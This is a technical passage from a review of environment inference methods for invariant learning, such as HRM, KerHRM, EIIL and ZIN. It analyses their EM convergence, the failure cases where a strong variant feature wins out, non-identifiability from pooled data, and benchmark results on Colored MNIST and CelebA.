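| GroupDRO with all group labels | 83% | 80% |

Complete group labels raised worst-group accuracy by 23 points on Waterbirds and 35 on CelebA. Without them, the best method raised it by 5 points on Waterbirds and 4 on CelebA. On both datasets, GroupDRO with incomplete labels did worse than ERM, so using partial group labels can be worse than using none. CelebA would therefore be a demanding test for the alternating methods, but EDNIL's published image experiments do not include it.

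Newer work has narrowed the difference on CelebA with the help of auxiliary variables. In *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, ECTR reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.6% with observed environments and 71.2% with environments inferred from these variables. The accuracy of the method it builds on fell further, from 72.8% to 66.4%. These scores are not comparable with the 2022 results because the newer study constructs its own correlation between the target and another attribute.

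ECTR updates its environments and its predictor in separate steps, which resembles HRM's loop. But HRM and EDNIL use only the inputs and labels, so ECTR's results do not show how well those two methods would find the groups.

In separate runs with observed environments, ECTR reached 73.9% in the worst environment on CelebA, while V-REx, which penalizes differences in average loss between environments, reached 60.1%. The choice of invariant learner therefore made a difference of nearly 14 points, whereas inferring the environments lowered ECTR's result by about two points. If the same holds for HRM's loop, replacing its gradient variance penalty could matter as much on images as improving its clusters.

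Matymov and colleagues also tested UAED, the 2025 method that learns a distribution over transformations, on Waterbirds. With a ResNet-50, UAED combined with GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 86.0% for GroupDRO alone. They took the 86.0% from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the method. With a ResNet-18, GroupDRO scored 78.0% both with and without UAED. The gain is therefore uncertain, and because GroupDRO normally receives the groups, the experiment provides little evidence about discovering them.

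KerHRM's memory requirement is the immediate obstacle to such tests. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, so the tangent features of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images would fill a table of roughly 100 billion numbers, or about 400 gigabytes at four bytes per number. By comparison, EDNIL trained on Waterbirds in 40 minutes with 7 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Even with enough memory, the few directions that KerHRM keeps might capture the background instead of the difference between a landbird and a waterbird. Results on Colored MNIST do not show whether this would happen, because the only variant feature in that dataset is color, which takes two values.

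## Whether the alternation converges and whether repeating it helps

HRM and KerHRM fit a new mixture and a new predictor in every round, so they need more computation than a method that infers environments once. For the extra rounds to help, EM has to converge within each clustering step, the mask has to stop changing between rounds, and the final mask has to keep the right features. The loop can meet the first two conditions and still return a predictor based on V.

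### What EM guarantees within one clustering step

EM never lowers the likelihood of the mixture it fits. For a single data point, any membership probabilities r_j that sum to one give a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log \sum_j q_j h_j \;\ge\; \sum_j r_j \log \frac{q_j h_j}{r_j}$$

The two sides are equal when the r_j are the membership probabilities under the current models. The first half of an EM update sets the r_j to these probabilities, so the bound equals the likelihood. The second half then chooses the models and weights that maximize the bound summed over all points. Since the likelihood is never below the bound, it rises by at least as much as the bound does.

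The running example uses V as the only input, slopes of +0.5 and −0.5, and σ = 0.5. Leaving out the shared constant, the average log-likelihood starts at −1.18, rises to −0.51 after one update, and reaches about −0.50 after two. With σ fixed, the density at a data point has a maximum, so the likelihood is bounded above and its values must converge.

The alternation may converge to the wrong value. Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, point out that EM guarantees only a local optimum in most models, because the likelihood has several peaks. The split by S in the first round of the running example is such a peak. The split by V has a higher likelihood, but to reach it from the split by S, EM would first have to lower the likelihood, which it never does.

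Liu and colleagues list the lack of a convergence guarantee for the clustering step as a limitation of HRM. They explain that such an analysis requires a distance between data points, and that a relation between features and label cannot be computed for a single point. This is a good reason to doubt that the step finds the right clusters, but it should still converge, because EM can raise its likelihood without a distance between points. The simpler procedure in the released code should also stop. Moving a point to the cluster with the smallest error cannot raise the total squared error, and neither can refitting a cluster by least squares. Since there are only finitely many ways to divide the points, the error can fall only finitely many times.

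### When EM finds the true regressions

Statisticians have proved stronger results for data that really come from a mixture of regressions. Balakrishnan and colleagues studied two equally common groups with opposite slopes, θ and −θ, and little noise. If EM starts within a distance of ‖θ‖/32 of the truth, each update at least halves the error, given unlimited data. For slopes of +1 and −1, this means starting between about 0.97 and 1.03. The condition is not necessary, since EM also works from 0.5 in the running example.

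Kwon, Qian and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Two Component Linear Regression*, showed that EM doesn't need to start close to the truth in the same model. An EM update can move the estimate further from the truth, so they track the angle between the estimate and the truth instead of the distance. This angle shrinks with every update unless the start is exactly perpendicular to the truth, which has probability zero for a random start. In 100 dimensions, a typical random start is about 84° away from one of the two solutions. The number of updates needed to get within 60° grows only with the logarithm of the dimension.

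Convergence is harder to guarantee with more than two groups. *EM Converges for a Mixture of Many Linear Regressions* (Kwon and Caramanis, 2019) proves it for any number of regressions k, with unequal weights, provided that the gap between the slopes, relative to the noise, grows roughly in proportion to k. EM must also start close to all the true slopes, within a fraction of the smallest gap that shrinks roughly as 1/k. The proof for finite data uses a fresh batch of data for each update, which EM does not seem to need in practice.

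Luo and Hashemi (2025), in *Structural Properties, Cycloid Trajectories and Non-Asymptotic Guarantees of EM Algorithm*, again considered two groups with opposite slopes, but let the groups' weights be unequal and unknown. For data without noise, they proved convergence from any start with a finite sample. Progress is slow at first if the start is nearly perpendicular to the truth. Once the angle between the estimate and the truth is small, the angle after each update is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, so convergence is very fast near the end.

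*Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities* (2026) similarly reports that theory has established global convergence for two regressions and local convergence, under limits on the noise, for more than two. Some such restrictions are unavoidable. Kwon and colleagues note that finding the true slopes is NP-hard in general, even without noise, so no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently.

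### Why these proofs do not cover HRM

HRM breaks several assumptions that most of these proofs share.

| Assumption | Situation in HRM |
|---|---|
| Two groups have opposite slopes | The slopes for V in the running example are 0.92 in source A and −0.36 in source B |
| The inputs are Gaussian, with the same distribution in every group | The inputs are columns of a table, and their distribution can differ between sources |
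| The label is a linear prediction plus Gaussian noise | The label may be binary, and a linear model may not fit any of the sources |
| The noise level is known | The user chooses σ |

In the running example, HRM's clusters are useful even though their slopes match neither source, so HRM does not need to recover the true slopes. It needs a proof that the clusters differ in how V predicts the label and agree in how S predicts it, and none of the EM results addresses that property.

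The first round is the furthest from the theory. If the sufficiency assumption holds, V adds no information about the label once S is known, so the distribution of the label given the complete input is the same in every source. A mixture fitted to all the features therefore has only one relation to recover, however many sources there are. *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* covers a simple case of this, in which two regressions are fitted to data whose groups do not differ. The two fitted slopes converge to the same value.

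HRM therefore can get started only if at least one of its assumptions fails, as happens in both of its simulations. In the selection-bias simulation, the linear cluster models cannot represent the product of three features, and V acts as a proxy for that product to a different degree in each source. In the simulation where the label causes V, sufficiency fails because V carries information about the label's noise. If the cluster model were flexible and the data satisfied sufficiency, the first round could separate points only by noise.

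### No single quantity has to improve between rounds

A standard way to prove that an alternating method converges is to find one quantity that both steps improve. In EM this quantity is the likelihood, and in DynaInfer it is the prediction error. HRM has no such quantity, because its two steps have different objectives and each step changes the problem that the other solves.

Both objectives can get worse when the method is working. Suppose the clustering step starts by splitting the running example randomly in half. The gradients are then the same in both halves, so the invariant learning step keeps both S and V. With λ = 1 and α = 0.05, its objective is 0.57 for the squared error plus 0.10 for the two features, or 0.67. If the next split separates the points by whether V agrees with Y, the step does best by keeping only S, which improves the predictor but raises the objective by a third,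 to 0.89.

The likelihood can fall for a similar reason. Regressing on V alone is the same as regressing on S and V with the slope of S fixed at zero, so removing S can never raise the best likelihood. At σ = 1, if both clusters use the pooled regression, removing S lowers the average log-likelihood from −0.29 to −0.32. HRM is supposed to remove S, so a fall in likelihood doesn't mean it has failed.

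A weaker argument for convergence relies on counting the possible masks. Suppose the mask contains only zeros and ones and both steps are deterministic, so the next mask depends only on the current one. With d features there are 2^d masks, so the loop must eventually repeat one. From then on, it either keeps that mask or cycles through the same sequence of masks.

The running example has four possible masks. If the first round finds the split by V, the mask goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Each of the other three masks leads back to itself. For instance, the mask (1, 1) leaves the clustering step with no features, so the split is random and the invariant learning step keeps both features again. The loop therefore converges from every starting mask, but two of the three masks where it can stop use V.

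HRM meets neither condition of the counting argument, because its masks can take any value between 0 and 1, and both its EM initialization and its assignment of points are random. It can keep moving between nearby masks, or jump to a different one after a poor EM initialization. The limit on rounds ensures that the program ends, but the mask may still be changing when it does.

### The argument for mutual promotion

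Liu and colleagues expect the two steps to improve each other, which they call mutual promotion. They support the claim that a better predictor improves the next clustering mainly with HRM's Theorem 4.2, according to which the true sources are at least as far apart given V alone as given all the features.

Take two sources A and B. Write D_V for the KL divergence between their label distributions given V, and D_X for the divergence given the complete input. The proof rearranges the logarithms in the two divergences and arrives at

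$$D_V - D_X = I^{c}(Y; S \mid V) - I_A(Y; S \mid V)$$

The last term is the information S adds about the label in source A when V is known. The term with superscript c measures the same benefit for a model trained on source B that predicts in source A.

In the running example, S adds only 0.02 bits within source A, because V is already right 96% of the time there. A model from source B predicts as if V were wrong most of the time, so S adds 0.21 bits when that model is used in source A. The 0.19-bit difference matches the rise in divergence from 1.17 to 1.36 bits.

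The proof is correct, but the theorem only restates its premise in terms of divergences. Liu and colleagues assume that the benefit across sources is at least as large as the benefit within either source, which is the same as assuming that the right-hand side is not negative. This assumption is plausible and holds in the running example.

Their sufficiency assumption makes even this premise unnecessary. If sufficiency holds, all sources have the same label distribution given the complete input, so D_X is zero. D_V cannot be smaller, because a KL divergence is never negative. The result then does give a good reason to remove S, because all the visible differences between the sources appear only when S is left out.

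The theorem also compares only two extremes, clustering on all features and clustering on exactly the right variant features. A loop passes through masks that are partly wrong, and for mutual promotion, each small improvement in the mask would have to improve the next split.

Finally, the distances in the theorem are between the true sources, not the clusters that EM finds. In the running example, the two cluster models predict V and −V in both rounds. With σ = 0.5, the KL divergence between them is 2²/(2 × 0.25) = 8 nats with or without S among the inputs. Removing S helps by keeping EM from splitting the data by S, but it does not move these two cluster centers further apart.

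### A correct solution that the loop may not reach

HRM's Theorem 4.3 concerns the end point of the alternation. According to its first part, if the environments have the same invariance set as all possible environments, the invariant learning step finds the maximal invariant predictor. According to its second part, given the right predictor and pooled data from all the environments, some split both minimizes the clustering objective and has the right invariance set.

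The second part is weaker than it sounds, since other splits can reach the same minimum. As noted in the proof, a mixture of the true sources reproduces the pooled relation between V and the label exactly. In the running example, a mixture of A and B does so, but so do two identical clusters in which V is right 80% of the time, and these would not help to reject V. The appendix states the result more strongly, for the environments that HRM learns, but its proof shows only that a suitable split exists.

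HRM's actual cluster models make the theorem harder to apply. They assume Gaussian errors of a fixed width, and no such model describes a binary label that agrees with V 96% of the time. The split that EM selects in the running example is useful, but it is not the mixture of true sources that the proof uses.

Liu and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that if one step is optimal, the other is too, so the method has a global optimum. At most, this means that the loop can stay at the right solution once it is there. To show that the loop moves toward that solution, one would have to show that each round shrinks the remaining error, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did for EM near the true slopes. Neither the HRM paper nor the KerHRM paper has such a result for the outer loop.

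### KerHRM's rate-distortion argument

In the KerHRM paper, Liu and colleagues add an argument from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information a compressed description must keep to stay within a given error. They use the form of the clustering objective that equals the mutual information between points and clusters plus the prediction error divided by 2σ². They argue that if the relation between V and the label differs a lot between clusters, the optimization has to focus more on reducing the prediction error and less on reducing the mutual information. On this argument, the mutual information stays larger and the clustering is more accurate.

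The decomposition is a theorem, but this reading of it is informal, and its last step is wrong in general. Mutual information measures how definite the assignments are. It does not measure whether they separate the right things. For a split with no prediction error and no doubtful points, it depends only on the sizes of the clusters:

| Split of the running example | Mutual information |
|---|---|
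| By whether V agrees with Y | 0.50 |
| By whether S agrees with Y | 0.61 |
| By the label itself | 0.69 |

When the errors are equal, the objective minimizes the mutual information, so it favors the split by V. If more mutual information meant a more accurate clustering, the split by S would be better than the split by V, and the split by label would be the best.

Liu and colleagues' second intuition is that a smaller σ gives the prediction error more weight and so produces more clusters and more accurate ones. But the user chooses σ, and lowering it makes the assignments more definite even when the data come from a single source. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that they can verify the mutual promotion only empirically.

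### One round compared with the full loop

Both papers also test a one-pass version, which stops after the first round. The table shows some of their results. The error is the mean over the test environments in the two selection-bias rows, and the error in the furthest environment in the two rows on effects of the label. The last column gives the share of the full loop's improvement over ERM that the first round achieves.

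| Experiment | ERM | One round | Full loop | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, selection bias at r = 1.9, 10 features (error) | 0.510 | 0.488 | 0.449 | 36% |
| HRM, selection bias at r = 1.9, 40 features (error) | 0.528 | 0.477 | 0.465 | 81% |
| HRM, one effect of the label (error) | 0.689 | 1.430 | 0.320 | None |
| HRM, five effects of the label (error) | 0.980 | 0.533 | 0.335 | 69% |
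| KerHRM, scrambled classification at r₂ = 0.80 (accuracy) | 25.4% | 61.9% | 69.3% | 83% |
| KerHRM, scrambled regression at r = 2.3 (error) | 5.478 | 3.571 | 3.473 | 95% |
| KerHRM, Colored MNIST (accuracy) | 10.6% | 29.6% | 64.8% | 35% |

The full loop has the better average in all 17 settings for which the papers tabulate both versions. This is the best evidence that repetition helps, but the size of the benefit varies widely. In the scrambled regression, the extra rounds lower the error by only 0.098, which is less than the 0.28 difference between KerHRM's averages in two settings that should be about equally hard.

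With selection bias, the extra rounds reduce the variation in error across environments more than they reduce the mean error. In the 40-feature setting, the mean falls by 0.012, while the standard deviation across environments falls from 0.081 to 0.015 and the worst error from 0.553 to 0.482. The first round had therefore left some dependence on the biased features, whose effect on the error partly canceled out when averaged over positive and negative correlations.

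In the setting with one effect of the label, by contrast, the first round did harm. Its error was 1.060 even in the first training environment, where the full loop reached 0.317. Relying on V cannot explain such a high training error, since V predicts the label well there. The first round must have used the invariant features badly, probably by discarding some of them. This is the clearest case in which later rounds corrected a mistake instead of repeating it.

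On Colored MNIST, the extra rounds made the predictor rely less on color. Based on estimates from the training and test scores, the one-pass version correctly classified about 90% of the images whose color matched the label and 23% of those whose color contradicted it, compared with 66% and 65% for the full loop.

These comparisons do not show which part of the repetition is responsible. The full loop removes the invariant features before it clusters again, but it also gets several new EM starts and random assignments. The published comparisons do not include a control that repeats the clustering step equally often on all the features. If that control did worse than the full loop, the difference would come from removing the invariant features.

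### What happens to the environments over the rounds

Liu and colleagues also tracked KerHRM during training on Colored MNIST. After each round, they recorded training and test accuracy and used KL divergence to measure how much the relationship between color and label differed between the learned environments. The divergence and the test accuracy rose together.

This curve is more informative than the final scores because it tracks the quantity that the clustering step is supposed to increase. Splitting by digit shape would not raise the divergence for color, so the environments were getting better at exposing color as the variant feature. This fits the explanation that the feedback improves the split and the split improves the predictor. However, the curve comes from one task with one variant feature, and drawing it requires knowing which features are variant.

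A test of plain HRM in the selection-bias simulation at r = 1.9 compared the environments from the first clustering with those after feedback. It measured the distance between environments using Task2Vec, which represents datasets as vectors. The learned environments were much farther apart after feedback. This is weaker evidence than the color curve, because a general distance between datasets can also grow when the split changes the relation between S and the label.

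### The number of clusters and the speed of convergence

KerHRM does not seem to need the right number of clusters, K. Liu and colleagues varied K in the scrambled classification task with r₂ = 0.80, where the data came from two environments.

| K | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.1% | 69.3% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 66.8% |

The test scores differ by at most three points and show no clear trend up to K = 4. All are far above plain HRM's 48.8%. The experiment covers only one simulation, with five copies of the same kind of variant signal, so it does not show how many clusters a dataset with several unrelated variant features would need.

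Speed was more sensitive to K, and the clustering step converged much more slowly when K was far from the right number. The theory of EM with surplus components suggests a reason. *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* compares two ways of starting EM when one of the two regressions is superfluous. If EM starts from unequal weights, halving the remaining error takes a roughly fixed number of additional updates. Equal weights are a natural choice for someone who doesn't know the sizes of the sources, but the total number of updates then grows with the inverse square of the target error, so halving that error takes about four times as many updates.

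Surplus clusters can also make the fitted slopes less accurate. With n data points and d features, the error is of order (d/n)^(1/2) if the weights are fixed at clearly unequal values, and (d/n)^(1/4) if they are fixed near equality. For ten features and 2,000 points, these are about 0.07 and 0.27, ignoring constant factors. The theory covers only one surplus regression and data whose inputs do not predict the label, so it is only indirect evidence about KerHRM with three surplus clusters.

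### When to stop

In the notes to HRM's code, Liu describes repetition more cautiously than the papers do, writing that the next round sometimes fails to improve the results and may make them worse. The tables do not contradict this, because they report averages over five or ten runs and compare only the first round with the end of the loop. In the later test by Huang and colleagues, half of KerHRM's runs on Colored MNIST still relied on color at the end.

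Liu also warns that the settings differ greatly between tasks. One, called alpha in the code, ranges from 0.1 to 1,000 and needs careful tuning. A bad setting could make an extra round harmful even if the clusters were good. For example, it could close the gate for S, so that the next clustering step would receive S again and could split the data by it.

Neither step's objective reliably shows which round to stop at. Accuracy on held-out pooled data is misleading too, since in the running example it falls when the predictor switches from V to S. On Colored MNIST, KerHRM's training accuracy fell from 80.2% after one round to 65.4% after the full loop, so a user who chose the round by training accuracy alone would have kept the worse predictor.

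## When the method keeps the wrong features

HRM finds the right predictor in the running example partly because the variant feature V predicts the label better than S in the pooled data, 80% versus 70%. Suppose instead that S matches the label 90% of the time in both sources and nothing else changes. ERM then puts a weight of about 0.67 on S and 0.28 on V, so its decisions always follow S, and it stays 90% accurate even when V agrees with the label only 10% of the time. HRM is likely to keep V and reject S, which would make it 10% accurate under the same shift.

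### Two stable solutions

With a small σ and no intercept, the first round can fit every label by splitting on V or on S, and the likelihood then depends only on the cluster sizes. If a feature agrees with the label at rate p, splitting by that feature gives an average log-likelihood of −H(p), apart from the shared constant, where

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

is the entropy of the cluster sizes in nats. The likelihood favors the split with the lower entropy, which is the one by the feature whose agreement rate is furthest from 50%.

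The entropy is 0.50 for V. For S it is 0.61 at an agreement rate of 70% and 0.33 at 90%, so the best first split in the modified example follows S. This assumes σ is about 0.25 or less. At σ = 0.5, a mixture with one cluster predicting S and the other predicting V fits about as well, and both features then look unstable.

When the clustering step splits the data by S, the invariant learning step keeps V and passes S back, so the clustering step finds the same split again. The loop therefore has two stable solutions, one for each feature it can keep. The table compares them for λ = 1, α = 0.05 and equally weighted clusters.

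| S agrees with Y | Feature kept | Clustering log-likelihood | Gradient variance penalty | Learning objective | Accuracy when V is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | S | −0.50 | 0 | 0.89 | 70% |
| 70% | V | −0.61 | 0 | 0.69 | 10% |
| 90% | S | −0.50 | 0 | 0.41 | 90% |
| 90% | V | −0.33 | 0 | 0.69 | 10% |

A user cannot detect the error from a single run, because the clusters fit every label and the penalty is zero in all four rows. Comparing runs from different starting points helps only if the user already knows whether the stable feature is the stronger one. The run with the highest likelihood keeps the weaker feature, which is correct in the 70% case, while the run with the lowest learning objective keeps the stronger feature, which is correct in the 90% case.

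When the agreement rates are close, chance can decide the first split. If S is right 78% of the time and V 80%, S will still be right more often than V in about one in seven samples of 1,000 points.

The modified example satisfies Liu and colleagues' heterogeneity assumption, which requires S to add at least as much information about the label across sources as within either source. With S at 90%, it adds at least 0.91 bits across sources and at most 0.47 bits within one. Their Theorem 4.3 shows only that a suitable split exists, so it does not help here.

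### Benchmarks with a strong variant feature

Colored MNIST is on the favorable side of the entropy condition. In the version used for KerHRM, color matches the label in 85% of the pooled images and the digit's shape matches it in 80%, which gives entropies of 0.42 and 0.50 nats. Shape predicts the label even less well if the network misreads some digits. If label noise were below 15%, a perfect digit reader would predict the label better than color does, and the best two-way split would follow shape.

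The scrambled classification test was meant to have the same bias. Liu and colleagues gave the variant features less noise than the invariant ones so that a model would be more likely to use them. In the pooled data, the attribute behind the variant features agrees with the label 80% to 85% of the time, depending on the setting. But if the noise variance is 3.0, as published, the five invariant features together would predict the label correctly about 90% of the time, making them the stronger signal. If 3.0 is actually the standard deviation, as the reported accuracies suggest, they would be correct only about 77% of the time and would be the weaker signal.

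Good scores on Colored MNIST are therefore weak evidence that the loop identifies stable features, and the same may be true of the scrambled test. A method that discarded the most predictive signal, whether or not that signal was stable across sources, could also do well on such data.

### Experiments that reverse the order

The clearest reversals come from tests of EIIL, which also tends to split the data by the strongest feature. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise on Colored MNIST while color stayed 85% reliable in the pooled training data. Above 20% noise, EIIL matched or outperformed IRM trained with environment labels. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, EIIL failed and ERM did well.

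The reversal should begin at 15% if the reference model identifies every digit correctly. EIIL kept some of its advantage beyond that point, perhaps because color was easier for the network to learn than shape. When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-coded color classifier, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the reference model caused the failure rather than the invariant learning step. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the environments and the predictor, as HRM does, but saw no benefit in their experiments.

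A simulation in *ZIN* includes cases where the condition holds and cases where it fails. S agrees with the label at a constant rate, while V agrees 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and less often in the second. The table gives mean accuracy over four test environments. V's pooled rate is the average of its rates in the two halves, which are equal in size.

| S agrees with Y | V agrees with Y, pooled | ERM | EIIL | Change from ERM to EIIL |
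|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 75.4% | 38.4% | −37.0 points |
| 90% | 90% | 68.7% | 50.8% | −18.0 points |
| 90% | 95% | 60.6% | 62.0% | +1.4 points |
| 80% | 85% | 59.7% | 64.9% | +5.2 points |
| 80% | 90% | 55.9% | 68.4% | +12.5 points |
| 80% | 95% | 52.9% | 70.1% | +17.3 points |

EIIL improves on ERM only where V is the stronger feature, and the improvement grows as V becomes stronger relative to the other feature. HRM scored about 50% in all six settings, so its results here provide no evidence about the entropy condition. The test would be more informative if HRM learned a useful predictor in the favorable settings.

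### One pool, two explanations

A better clustering algorithm could not solve the problem in general, because different sources can produce exactly the same pooled data. *ZIN* gives a counterexample with a binary label, two binary features and two sources of equal size.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ agrees with Y in the two sources | 75% and 75% | 80% and 70% |
| X₂ agrees with Y in the two sources | 80% and 90% | 85% and 85% |
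| Invariant feature | X₁ | X₂ |
| Both features are right, pooled | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Only X₁ is right, pooled | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Only X₂ is right, pooled | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Neither is right, pooled | 3.75% | 3.75% |

The running example has the same ambiguity. If S were right 90% of the time in one source and 50% in another equally large source, and V were right 80% of the time in both, the pooled frequencies would be the same as for A and B. The right predictor would then use V.

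The *ZIN* experiments include an image version of the counterexample. In ordinary Colored MNIST, X₁ is the digit's shape and X₂ is its color, so the first explanation applies. In a second dataset, MCOLOR, the other explanation applies because color is the invariant feature and shape agrees with the label in only 10% of test examples. The comparison includes LfF (Learning from Failure), which gives more weight to examples that a biased network gets wrong.

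| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL's training accuracy was similar on Colored MNIST (72.5%) and MCOLOR (74.0%), so it was little help in predicting that one predictor would fail. IRM succeeded on both datasets because its environment labels distinguish the two explanations.

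The limit applies to every method that uses only the pooled data. Any rule based on shape and color, even one that sometimes chooses at random, has a test accuracy of about 55% or less on at least one of the two datasets. To do better on both, a method would have to produce different rules from identical training data.

*ZIN* generalizes the counterexample by proving that, for any pooled distribution of this kind, another process with different invariant features produces the same distribution. One such process always has a single source, in which the relation between the complete input and the label never changes. A method needs an additional assumption to choose between these processes. According to *ZIN*, HRM assumes that variant features differ more between clusters than invariant features do.

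### When the pool contains traces of the sources

The theorem allows features and labels to be related in any way. Restricting these relations can make the sources distinguishable again. Suppose S has a standard normal distribution and the label is Y = S + noise in both sources. The variant feature is V = 2Y + noise in source A and V = −Y + noise in source B, and all the noise is Gaussian with variance 1.

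Among pooled points with Y near 3, S forms one bell curve around 1.5, while V forms two groups, around 6 and −3. If every relation within a source is a straight line with Gaussian noise, a single source cannot produce two groups. The pooled data then show that there are several sources and that the relation between V and Y is what changes between them.

HRM's clustering models, a mixture of two linear regressions, have the right form for these data because the best prediction of Y is linear in each source and differs between them. It is (S + 2V)/5 in source A and (S − V)/2 in source B. However, HRM uses the same fixed σ for both sources, which is wrong for at least one of them because the residual variance is 0.2 in A and 0.5 in B.

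Binary data can also contain traces of the sources if there are several variant features. Suppose a second feature W agrees with the label at the same rates as V, 96% in source A and 32% in source B, and that the two features' errors are independent within each source. In the pool, both features agree with the label on about 72% of the points, compared with 64% if their errors were independent overall. This excess reveals the sources only if we already assume that errors are independent within each source, because a single source with correlated errors would fit the data equally well.

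These assumptions therefore resolve the counterexample only where there is reason to believe they hold. They are more plausible for a few physical measurements than for raw pixels. Traces can also be too weak to detect when the relations in the sources are similar.

### Choosing settings without environment labels

HRM needs values for σ, K, the penalty weights and the number of rounds. The usual way to choose settings is to hold out some of the data and keep the model with the highest accuracy on it. If the held-out data come from the same pool as the training data, this works against HRM. In the original running example, it favors V, which gives 80% accuracy, over S, which gives 70%. The best λ by this measure is zero, which removes the penalty.

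The KerHRM paper does not explain how Liu and colleagues avoided this problem. For Colored MNIST, they held out 2,000 pooled images and chose the number of reduced features, k, from 10, 15, 20 and 25 using validation results. Yet training accuracy was 65.4% for the full loop and 80.2% after one round. Accuracy measured on 2,000 images has a standard error of about one point, so chance probably does not explain the selection of a model that scores so much lower on the pool. Liu and colleagues may have set the penalty weight and the number of rounds in some other way and used validation only for k.

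The penalty weight is especially hard to guess. Liu's notes on the HRM code do not define `alpha`, the setting that ranges from 0.1 to 1,000 across tasks. Liu recommends adjusting a separate setting, `lam`, to change the number of selected features, so `alpha` is probably the weight of the gradient variance penalty, which the HRM paper calls λ. Another setting, `hard_sum`, corresponds to the true number of stable features. Users do not know this number, so Liu suggests entering the total number of features and adjusting `lam` instead.

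The tests of EIIL show how much tuning can rely on information about the shift. For Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues used IRM's default settings without further tuning, but the search that produced those settings had used the test environment. On their version of the Adult income data, they tried 20 random settings for each method and kept the one with the best test score. They describe the resulting scores as overly optimistic.

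"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" tests its method, EIIL, on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, and chooses the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. EIIL raised worst-group test accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%. However, the selected reference model gave every comment the same prediction, so splitting the comments by its errors only separated toxic from non-toxic ones. The gain came from this split by label rather than from discovering hidden groups.

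Held-out learned environments, which EDNIL uses for tuning, are no substitute for such data, because they repeat the mistakes of the split.

Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model that does much worse on validation data than on the training data. The validation data should show the kind of shift expected at test time without matching the test distribution exactly. Very few labeled points may be enough to choose between two finished predictors. In the original running example, S would score higher than V about 99% of the time on 20 labeled points known to come from source B, because S is right on 70% of points from that source and V on 32%. The points have to come from a source where V does badly, since V would usually score higher on 20 points from source A.

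### Adding information from outside the pool

An auxiliary variable can identify the sources without labeling them directly. The method in *ZIN* uses such a variable Z, for example the date or place of each observation. A small network ρ turns Z into probabilities of belonging to each of K environments. The method then solves

$$\min_{f,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,f_1,\dots,f_K}\; R(f,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(f,\Phi) - R_k(f_k,\Phi)\big]$$

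where Φ selects or computes the features, f is the shared classifier, f_k is a separate classifier for environment k, and R_k is the loss there. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier would improve on the shared one. The partition network increases this difference, and the predictor has to choose features for which it stays small.

The split can depend on the label only through Z. In the running example, suppose Z is a date and source A is more common in the earlier data. Splitting by date gives the two parts different proportions of A and B, so V's agreement rate differs between them, while S's stays the same. No function of the date can separate the points where S is right from those where S is wrong, which removes the wrong solution even if S is right 90% of the time.

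Under some further assumptions, *ZIN* proves that the two conditions behind EDNIL's losses are both sufficient and necessary here. The first is that no split allowed by Z may change the relation between S and the label. The second is that every variant feature must be unstable in at least one of these splits. A split that depends freely on the features and the label violates the first condition. EIIL splits the data this way, and HRM's clustering step has the same weakness because it also assigns points according to their labels.

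Choosing Z therefore requires some causal knowledge. A direct cause or effect of the label is unsuitable, because it contains information about the label that S does not. In a task that classifies land cover from satellite data and tests on Africa, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy with location as Z and 62.5% with climate variables, which help to predict the land cover directly. ERM reached 58.3%, and EIIL reached 64.8% without either location or climate variables.

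In the simulation with a time-varying V, ZIN's mean accuracy was within 0.3 points of IRM with true environment labels in all six settings, including those where S was the stronger feature. On CelebA, the task was to recognize smiling faces when smiling correlated with gender, and ZIN did not receive the gender labels. With one other annotation as Z, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. A poor auxiliary variable may not improve on ERM, but several related ones can recover much of the missing information.

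Newer methods also rely on outside information. ECTR, from 2026, can infer environments from auxiliary variables, and UAED, from 2025, requires a list of possible transformations. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, assume known environments and improve the selection of invariant features instead. Their method, Bayesian Invariant Prediction (BIP), gives each subset of features z a probability based on how well one shared model predicts the label compared with separate models for each environment:

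$$\log_2 P(z \mid \text{data}) = \log_2 P(z) + \sum_{e}\sum_{i \in e}\big[\log_2 G_z(i) - \log_2 L_{e,z}(i)\big] + \text{constant}$$

P(z) is the prior probability of the subset. G_z(i) is the probability that the model fitted to all the data assigns to the label of point i, and L_{e,z}(i) is the probability that the model for environment e assigns to it. For an invariant subset, the two models agree and the bracket is zero. With the true sources A and B, each point gives about 0.31 bits of evidence against V on average. After 100 points, S is more than a billion times as likely as V if their priors are equal.

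Wu and colleagues prove that the probability concentrates on the correct subset if only one subset is invariant, and that it concentrates faster when the environments differ more. In the running example, the empty subset is also invariant because half the labels are positive in both sources, so the prior has to favor S over using no features.

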